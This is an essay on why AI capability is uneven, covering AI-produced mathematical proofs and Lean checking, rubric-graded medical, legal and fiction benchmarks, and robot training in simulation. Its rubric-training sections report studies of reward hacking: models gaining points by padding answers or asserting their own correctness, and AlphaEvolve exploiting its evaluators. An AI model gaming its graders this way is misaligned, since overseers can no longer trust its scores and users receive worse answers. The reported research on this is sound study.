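| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Informal | 35 of 42 | Contest time limits, no tools; three former medalists graded |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Informal | 35 of 42 | Contest time limits; the Olympiad's own coordinators graded |
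| Seed-Prover | 2025 | Formal | 30 of 42, with a fifth full proof later | Several days, longer than students get |
| Aristotle | 2025 | Formal | Five of six problems | Harmonic's own test; Lean checked the proofs |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 2025 | Informal, with a trained grader | Five of six problems | Months after the contest, with heavy computing |

The 2025 systems all eventually solved the same five problems and missed the sixth, so formal and informal proof scored about the same. The informal systems did better on time, because two of them finished within the students' limit.

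Few people expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2025. The Decoder reports that prediction markets put the chance of this happening by the end of the year below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. A month before the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao said that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He gave a simple form of the verifiability explanation, that training was the obstacle because nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs.

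Suppose that in June 2025 someone who held the simple version gave a 30% chance that an informal system would match the formal ones, and someone who held data abundance gave a 70% chance. A reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely would, after the result, give data abundance a 70% probability. These numbers are invented, but the result clearly favors data abundance.

One good reply is that training on checkable tasks may have improved the model's prose proofs by transfer. OpenAI described the model as a general reasoner, trained with the same reinforcement learning system that helped produce ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. OpenAI has not published enough about the model for outsiders to test this explanation.

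The other reply is that a trained grader is also a verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that the method can work, so informal proof may be checkable. But a defender who counts graders as verifiers has the same loophole as one who counts rubrics, and needs to say in advance how accurate a grader must be. For example, the standard could be that it passes fewer than 5% of the proofs that experts reject.

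Olympiad scores can't settle much more of this, because informal systems had already reached 35 points and a perfect score in 2026 would have added only seven. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks.

### Navier–Stokes

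The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such flow can break down, and included both a written proof and a Lean version.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of an OpenAI system worked together for 88 hours on an informal proof, producing roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A different model then spent 17 hours formalizing it in Lean. Finding the proof therefore took about five times as long as formalizing it, and used far more agents.

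Outside mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but very hard to learn from. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

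A formal proof that passes a kernel's check is good evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the written proof is correct, because the kernel checks only the formal version. An AI system translating a written proof may repair a gap or take another route, leaving the original gap in the paper.

Hales describes OpenAI's result as a breakdown "with forcing", meaning an outside force acts on the fluid. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result that needs no such force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

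### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

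About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what a reader has to establish before trusting such code:

- whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper
- whether the code compiles
- whether it proves that statement and not an altered one
- whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel

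A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Buzzard found that for around 38 (13%) of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

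As of mid-November, mathematicians had not systematically run these tests on the release, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. They had also not confirmed the release's most famous claims. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

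The three withdrawals are only weak evidence for formal checking. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, but a single error caused all three withdrawals, and about 55% of all the papers had no Lean code. Even if formal checking made no difference, an error would have occurred among the papers without Lean code slightly more than half the time.

Later that month OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, so outsiders cannot check it yet. Yang–Mills theory underlies particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem.

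### A proof that exists only in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859 when Alpöge announced a proof on the same day as his Navier–Stokes paper. He worked with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean. He offered a formal proof without an informal one, the reverse of OpenAI's order of work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

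The checks were much stronger than those on OpenAI's papers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified the proof a day later, after going through Buzzard's four points. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written kernels accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. These precautions matter because Lean has had a soundness bug, and a system that trains against a checker may learn to exploit its flaws, as AlphaEvolve did with its evaluators.

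The statement could also be trusted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described adding it to Mathlib well before the AI proof existed. By contrast, when the start-up Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them.

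Mathematicians have not accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the usual sense. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

Forecasters also failed to predict this result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. It also reports that Tao had recently speculated about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

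### Formal checking as a tool

By late 2026, Lean was mostly a tool that general models used. OpenAI's model found its Navier–Stokes proof in prose and another model formalized it. Claude wrote the Riemann proof with months of guidance from an expert. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model check a paper in Lean. Specialist companies such as Axiom and Math Inc. still work on formal proof, and the boundary between formal and informal systems was never sharp, since the Aristotle system drafted informal arguments before formalizing them. But a contest between the two kinds of system no longer describes how most of the leading results are produced.

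This supports the verifiability explanation less than it may seem to. Lean contributed to these results mainly during the work or after it, so they are little evidence of whether training on Lean rewards made the models good at mathematics. Greenblatt's account of checks that a system can use while it works fits the results better, and it also explains how models manage such long proofs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how, in September, an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

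Hales's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the same work would take people. The Kepler project produced about 500,000 lines in 20 work-years, or 25,000 lines a year. At that rate, the 13 million lines that Anthropic's model wrote in 11 days would take 520 work-years. Machine-written proofs are bloated, though, and when researchers pruned a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, it shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Shrinking the model's output by the same proportion would lower the estimate to about 200 work-years. The Kepler team used other proof languages, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

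Even so, the job was much longer than the horizon of about 12 hours that METR measured for a leading model in February, so length alone can't be what stops models here. A defender of the task-horizon explanation could reply that a formal proof breaks into thousands of lemmas, small results that a system can prove separately. Lemmas in Lean are easy both to check and to separate, so we can't tell from this project which property mattered more. People had also published the proof decades earlier, so the model didn't have to discover it.

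This evidence gives mixed support to the data-abundance explanation. Models started from a small human-written library and now write more Lean than people ever have, so a shortage of examples did not limit them for long. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of machine-written topology in two weeks, in a proof language less popular among mathematicians than Lean, which suggests a model can manage with even fewer examples. A defender can reply that skill at Lean transfers from abundant prose mathematics and code.

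The commercial-effort explanation fits how much computing power OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumors that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, so prestige seems to have motivated it more than revenue. But the effort doesn't explain why the same general models did well at both formal and informal proof, which the baseline explains more simply.

The roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts that still have no Lean code could provide a better test. OpenAI has said that it will keep adding formal proofs. Researchers could draw 50 of the manuscripts at random, try to formalize each one, and count how many contain an error or a gap that needs a new idea. Someone who thinks that models are reliable only where a program checks them might expect 15, while someone who thinks that abundant text and trained graders are enough might expect one or two. Researchers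 would have to count separately the papers that they can't formalize because Mathlib lacks the definitions. The sample would also cover only work that OpenAI chose to publish, so the result would depend on OpenAI's selection as well as the model.

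## Writing and legal judgment graded by rubric

Lean's kernel can check a proof, but no program can tell whether a short story is moving or whether a court should strike out a contract term as unfair, and competent people disagree about both. The data-abundance explanation predicts that models should do well in both fiction and law, because people have published vast numbers of novels, court opinions, briefs and contracts. The verifiability explanation predicts slow progress unless a rubric can replace an answer key. The commercial-effort explanation predicts faster progress in law, because law firms will pay far more for a reliable contract review than anyone pays for a short story.

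The tacit-knowledge explanation gives a reason to doubt rubrics. Readers often recognize good prose without being able to say why it is good, and a rubric can include only criteria that someone can write down.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and they tried the method on medical and science questions:

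1. For each question, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program turns those decisions into a score between 0 and 1.
5. RL strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens the others.

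The score in step 4 is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. In another version, which did slightly better, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

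Suppose a client asks whether she can still sue the builder of a faulty roof. The rubric and the two answers below are invented, but the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct deadline for suing | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises whether this client can still sue | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains the exception for hidden defects | 0.7 | No | Yes |
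| Lists the next steps | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids citing cases that don't exist | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.0 / 3.9 = 0.51 |

The average is 0.63, so training strengthens answer A by about 0.12 and weakens answer B by the same amount, as a lawyer would want.

Suppose a later attempt repeats answer B and adds that the client "may still be able to sue, depending on the facts". A careless grader might mistake this for advice. The score would then rise to 3.0 / 3.9, or 0.77, higher than answer A's, even though the new answer still cites a case that doesn't exist.

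A careful grader would not make that mistake, but the model could still gain points without giving better advice. Answer A would get a perfect score of 1.0 if the model added a textbook paragraph about hidden defects and a standard list of next steps. The score would stay at 1.0 even if these additions contained two false statements, because no criterion covers those errors.

Rubrics did help in the original experiments. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. The model scored 23.9% when the grader marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It scored 35.9% with rubrics written by a language model from reference answers, and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians.

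The reference answers account for much of this gain. When a language model wrote the rubrics without them, the trained model scored 32.0%, almost the same as the 31.7% it scored when the grader had a reference answer and no rubric. An expert's answer is recorded human work, so the result gives some support to the data abundance explanation as well as the verifiability one.

### HealthBench and its successors

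Medicine has the best-documented rubric benchmarks, and researchers have copied their design in law. HealthBench, which OpenAI built with the help of 262 physicians, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *Medmarks* (2026) groups the criteria under accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that the best model in the original tests scored 60% overall and 32% on the 1,000 hardest conversations.

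The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, had outscored physicians by April 2025. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, which is a weakness even though OpenAI found that the model's grades matched physicians' about as often as physicians' matched one another's.

Later benchmarks make it harder to collect easy points. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two of them. HealthBench Professional uses questions that clinicians ask in their work and has a length penalty, which Onyeije's teaching slides (2026) explain. PhysicianBench tests agents on electronic health records. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also uses physicians' rubrics.

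| Benchmark | Size | Rule against easy points |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria | None of the three below |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 cases | Loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 cases, 75,000 criteria | Scores zero if an answer meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria |
| PhysicianBench | 100 cases, 670 checkpoints | A case counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint |

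The second rule takes about 5.9 points off a 4,000-character answer. According to Onyeije, a version of GPT-5.4 built for clinicians still scored significantly higher than physicians. *HealthBench Professional* says its designers chose cases partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's own models, so its scores don't estimate performance in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* names HealthBench and HealthBench Professional as measures of the company's progress, which gives its staff a reason to raise those scores in particular.

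A model can earn a high total score and still have serious gaps. Ismail and colleagues asked clinicians to write five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Three leading models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. In one scenario, all three missed the main safety question, which was how to weigh the benefits of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, against its risks for a pregnant patient with asthma.

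The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because only ten criteria were trivial and the models did about as badly on criteria of medium weight. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%. Their finding that model graders agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of criteria is more useful for rubric training, because it means a model can usually apply a precise criterion once an expert has written it.

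### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A rubric's flaws matter more in training than in testing, because the model keeps whatever habits earn points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with two graders. A cheap one supplied the reward, and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, marked the same answers every 20 training steps but did not affect the training.

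On medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and was lower by step 600, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the stronger grader were merely too harsh, it would have given low marks throughout, so harshness can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

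Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to two sources, one of which is the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement, or treating a point as made when the answer only implied it.

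A stronger grader reduced that share to between 15% and 21%. Before training, the same grader had wrongly credited under 5% of medical criteria, judged against the verdicts of the three leading models. The two measures differ, but they suggest that a grader's accuracy before training overstates its accuracy during training.

The other source is the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. The three leading models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained version's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier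 to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong.

All these verdicts come from models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on individual criteria, but no person compared the whole answers, and the panel may simply have marked answers down for being long. They describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the worse answers as a correlation.

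*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models also learned to gain points by asserting that their answers were correct, and that scores fell when a grader ignored such claims. In one run, all eight of the model's answers earned full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those questions.

Researchers have found partial remedies. Yang and colleagues hide a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always works. This raised the stronger grader's scores late in training by up to 7 points, but they still fell well below their peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

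A rubric therefore has some of Wei's five properties of a good check. It is fast, a developer can run it at scale, and it gives partial credit. But it is not low-noise enough, and whether it reflects objective truth depends on who wrote it. Someone who explains uneven capability by verifiability and counts rubrics as checks should predict early gains followed by a plateau or a decline, and say roughly where the plateau will be.

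### What blind readers prefer

The best-known test of AI prose against professional writers used training data instead of rubrics. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading creative-writing programs and three AI systems to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing their source.

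When the systems worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI passage on quality was 0.13, or roughly one choice in nine, where a ratio of 1 is an even split. Lay readers were divided. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, continuing its training on those books alone. After that, expert readers preferred the AI passages for quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (about 65%), and for fidelity to the author's style, with a ratio of 8.16 (about 89%). The median cost was $81 per author.

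The study is good evidence that models can learn to write short literary passages without a check that scores each attempt. It also complicates the data-abundance explanation, because general models had already learned from a huge amount of prose and still wrote passages that experts disliked. Training on a small amount of carefully selected text made the difference, and someone had to choose to do that, as the commercial-effort explanation would suggest. The study is weaker evidence about original fiction, because imitating a known author over 450 words is easier than inventing a voice or sustaining a plot.

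Like image recognition, the experiment counts against the strong version of the tacit-knowledge explanation, since the authors never had to explain their styles.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also used rubrics to train a model on short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising but the stories stopped improving, which is a familiar pattern. When they trained on one criterion alone, such as plot coherence, the model kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

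Their method has the grader compare two stories at a time instead of giving each a mark. If the model writes eight stories and one of them beats five of the other seven, that story scores 5/7, or 0.71. The training also introduces a new criterion every 100 steps, so the model can't rely on one trick for long. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so when the fifth criterion arrives, the first four count for an eighth each.

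The grader was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, the small model being trained. Grading used no human ratings or stronger model. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories. On average, they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons.

Human readers therefore confirmed a gain from rubrics, which the medical studies could not do. The method works because a model can often recognize a better story than it usually writes. Defenders of the verifiability explanation can argue that this makes fiction partly checkable, but those who favor data abundance can reply that the model must have learned from text to recognize good stories.

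The gain is modest, though. The trained model still lost about 72% of its comparisons with Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family without the extra training. The study also didn't compare the trained model's stories with those of human writers, so it doesn't show whether rubrics would make a leading model better than a professional.

Having the grader compare pairs, rather than mark each answer separately, mattered much more for fiction than for medicine. In the researchers' automated tests, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of story comparisons with paired grading, but only 55.7% with separate marks. On HealthBench, switching to separate marks reduced the improvement only from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to verify a medical criterion, such as listing a drug's side effects, than to verify that a plot is clear. Legal tasks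 probably include both kinds of criteria.

### Legal tasks with an answer to find

Some legal work is close to checkable. A program can search a database to see whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer can read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Contract review also includes questions with definite answers, such as whether a lease lets the landlord end it early.

AI has done well on legal tasks graded by rubric. In 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published two reports comparing such products with lawyers working without AI. In the first, the AI products beat the lawyers at several kinds of document work, including answering questions about a document and summarizing it, but the lawyers were better at redlining (marking changes to a contract). In the second, on legal research, all four AI products scored higher overall than the lawyers. One was ChatGPT, a general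 product, so the advantage did not depend on software built for lawyers.

Scores are lower when a task calls for advice. PRBench, which Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI released in November 2025, applies HealthBench's approach to law and finance. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. The best model at the time scored 37% on the harder legal tasks and 39% on the harder finance tasks. Like HealthBench's hard subset, the harder tasks were chosen for their difficulty, and newer models have come out since.

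Agents did worse when they had to find and use the documents themselves. In January 2026 the company Mercor released APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from corporate lawyers, investment bankers and consultants. The best agent completed 24% of them on the first attempt. That low score may be due as much to the length of the tasks and the software involved as to difficulty with legal reasoning.

Law had a 49.8% success rate in the MIT survey, the lowest of any job family. This is some evidence against the data-abundance explanation, since few professions have published as much text. But Mertens and colleagues relied on raters from each occupation, and lawyers may be stricter than other workers about what a manager would accept. They also tested general models, so the result is weak evidence of what developers could achieve by spending heavily on law.

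The commercial effort and verifiability explanations lead to the same forecast for citation checking, because it is both valuable and checkable. They lead to different forecasts for advice that firms would pay a lot for but nobody can grade reliably, such as whether to settle a case. Heavy spending on that kind of advice would therefore help show which explanation is better.

### What two experiments with judges measured

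In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the materials from an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a simulated war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges' rulings had followed sympathy rather than precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and prompts that encouraged it to decide more like a judge made little difference.

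That study had no right answer to score against, so the difference could be a strength or a weakness. Someone who wants the law applied consistently would prefer the model, while someone who thinks judges should temper the law in hard cases would prefer the judges.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an experiment with a more definite answer, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can apply a legal rule to stated facts, but it belongs with the findable answers above, because the researchers could score the answers only by choosing a question the law largely settles.

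### Is a court ruling a verifier?

Courts have issued millions of rulings, each with a winner. A developer could hide the outcome of an old case, ask a model to predict it and reward correct predictions. This would be fast and cheap, and would give law something like an answer key.

But the answer key would be noisy, because judges disagree. Suppose two judges who hear the same contested case agree 75% of the time. If each takes the more common view with the same probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which makes p about 0.85. A model that always gave the more common view would still miss about 15% of the rulings, and training would penalize it for them. The noise would have been much worse in the car-accident experiment, where a model that predicted the judges perfectly would have been legally wrong almost half the time.

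Rulings also come from an unusual sample of disputes. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when the outcome is clear and go to court when it is not. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 900 are clear and 100 are close. If the parties settle 880 of the clear ones and 50 of the close ones, courts will decide 20 clear cases and 50 close ones. Close cases would make up 71% of the rulings but only 10% of the disputes, and a model trained on rulings would get few examples of the ordinary advice most clients need.

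The written record is also flawed because a judge usually writes the summary of the facts after reaching a decision and may emphasize the facts that support it. A model that reads the summary can pick up hints about the outcome that no lawyer has when first meeting a client. For a live dispute, the ruling may come years later, as patient outcomes do in medicine, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different argument.

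A ruling is a reasonable check on predictions of what courts will do, but it is a poor measure of the quality of legal judgment. Forecasts for law that are based on verifiability should make clear which of the two they cover. AI should get better at predicting rulings fairly quickly, up to the limit set by disagreement between judges.

### Does skill at checkable tasks spread?

Rubrics matter less if training on checkable tasks also makes models better at other tasks. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (April 2025), Toner asked where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how much improvement in those areas would "spill over into strong performance on other tasks".

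She distinguished tasks that are easy to verify from tasks that have a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a given substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. It is easy to check whether a poem follows certain constraints, even though there is no single right poem. By that test, parts of writing are already checkable, but not the parts that make people want to read it.

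Toner saw early signs that training in one area improved models in others. Models that had learned to notice mistakes and try again on mathematics could do the same elsewhere, and adding code to pretraining had improved reasoning on problems without code. Her best guess was that developers would automate grading in a few more areas, and that models would then need only small sets of carefully chosen examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, to become excellent at much else.

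Later evidence partly supports her. OpenAI's Olympiad proofs in prose may be a case of spillover, and the literary fine-tuning experiment showed that a modest set of books could turn a general model into a skilled imitator. But neither isolates the effect of training on tasks with checkable answers. The fine-tuned model might have learned the authors' styles just as well without any RL on mathematics or code.

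Motwani and colleagues cite research finding that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as developers have done more reinforcement learning on the checkable ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards on problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards on open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. If skill spread completely from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, adding rubric rewards should not have helped. Both results are compatible with partial transfer, in which open-ended work improves but more slowly.

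The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a broader objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks jobs consist of many small tasks specific to one workplace, such as recognizing a type of cell in slides prepared by one laboratory's method, and that training a model on each would never be worthwhile. He concludes that AI needs to learn on the job as people do. His view differs from Toner's guess mainly in how many examples a new task needs and who has to supply them. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

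How much training on checkable tasks helps a model learn uncheckable work is disputed, but researchers could measure it directly. They would take two versions of the same model, one with RL on mathematics and code and one without, and fine-tune each on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of an open-ended task, such as writing advice letters to clients. Lawyers would then compare the letters blind with those of professionals. If the version with RL matched the professionals after 100 examples and the other needed 10,000, training on checkable tasks would have cut the examples needed to teach uncheckable work 100-fold. If both needed 10,000, progress in law and writing would depend on rubrics, collected examples and developers willing to pay for them.

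## Robotics with and without good simulators

In robotics, checking the result is usually easy, since anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over or folded a towel. Giving the robot enough practice can be harder. A robot can practise walking millions of times in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. But simulators are much less accurate for cloth, cables and food, and there are few recordings of people handling these materials in a form that robots can learn from. Explanations based on ease of checking therefore forecast similar progress in walking and towel folding, while explanations based on practice or data forecast faster progress in walking.

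### How a robot learns to walk in a simulator

Engineers start with a simulated robot that matches the real one's limb lengths, weights and motors. A neural network called a policy reads the simulated sensors and chooses motor commands, and a program scores each moment. A typical score adds points for moving at the requested speed and subtracts points for wasting energy, with a large penalty for falling. RL then makes the policy more likely to choose the commands that led to high scores.

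Suppose a computer simulates 4,000 copies of a robot at ten times real speed. It produces 40,000 hours of practice every hour, or 7.2 million attempts of 20 seconds each. One real robot would need to run nonstop for about four and a half years to do the same.

No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. Engineers therefore randomly vary the simulated physics between attempts, changing the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and sometimes pushing the robot. A policy that copes with all these variations will probably work on the real robot too, so engineers can often transfer it without further training.

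In 2025, researchers also varied the body, generating about 1,000 simulated robots with different shapes and joints and training walking policies on random subsets of them. Training on more bodies helped a policy control unfamiliar robots far more than extra data on the same bodies did, and the best policy also worked on real robots.

### Where contact breaks the match

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes that simulated training works well for flying, walking and backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Success in handling objects depends on changing contacts between gripper and object, tiny deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

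A simplified example shows why random physics helps less here. Two fingers holding a glass must each press with a force of at least:

grip force = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

A glass weighing 3 newtons (about 300 grams) needs 3 newtons of grip if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but 7.5 newtons if the glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.2. A robot that trains on this whole range of friction will learn to squeeze with 7.5 newtons every time, which might crush a paper cup of the same weight. A walking robot can be cautious without causing a similar problem, for instance by lifting its feet higher than necessary.

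Soft objects are also hard to simulate. A wooden block can rest on any of six sides, but a towel can be bunched up in countless ways, and a simulator has to get the physics right for all of them.

### What each explanation forecasts

Someone who explains uneven capability by verifiability should expect robots to first master the skills that simulators can reproduce. This forecast depends on Karpathy's version of the explanation, in which a task must also be resettable and allow many attempts. Ease of checking alone wouldn't support it, because a folded towel is about as easy to check as a steady walk.

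The data-abundance explanation implies that robots will get better at handling objects as people record more demonstrations. It gave little reason to expect early success at walking, since videos of people walking don't include the motor commands a robot needs. The tacit-knowledge explanation implies that robots will remain weak at tasks where people rely on touch, because nobody can describe exactly how hard they grip. The commercial-effort explanation implies that progress will follow investment, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots.

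The task-horizon explanation is of little use in robotics. In a picking test by the company Positronic Robotics, people took about 2.7 seconds per item. If task length determined what robots could do, they would have mastered this kind of work long ago.

The success of walking learned in simulation favors the verifiability explanation over the data-abundance one, because the training used very little recorded human work. But walking may also be an easier control problem, with fewer kinds of contact.

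### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video paired with motion commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much data as the vision-language model was trained on.

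The estimate depends heavily on how fast data is collected. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025 by the robotics start-up Generalist, claimed 270,000 hours of data (about 31 years) and 10,000 more hours each week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year. Generalist claimed over half a million hours in April 2026, roughly what a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced.

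Goldberg might not count these hours. According to Generalist's later announcement, people wearing devices recorded the data without a robot, so it lacks robot motion commands. But a useful robot may not need as much data as a chatbot.

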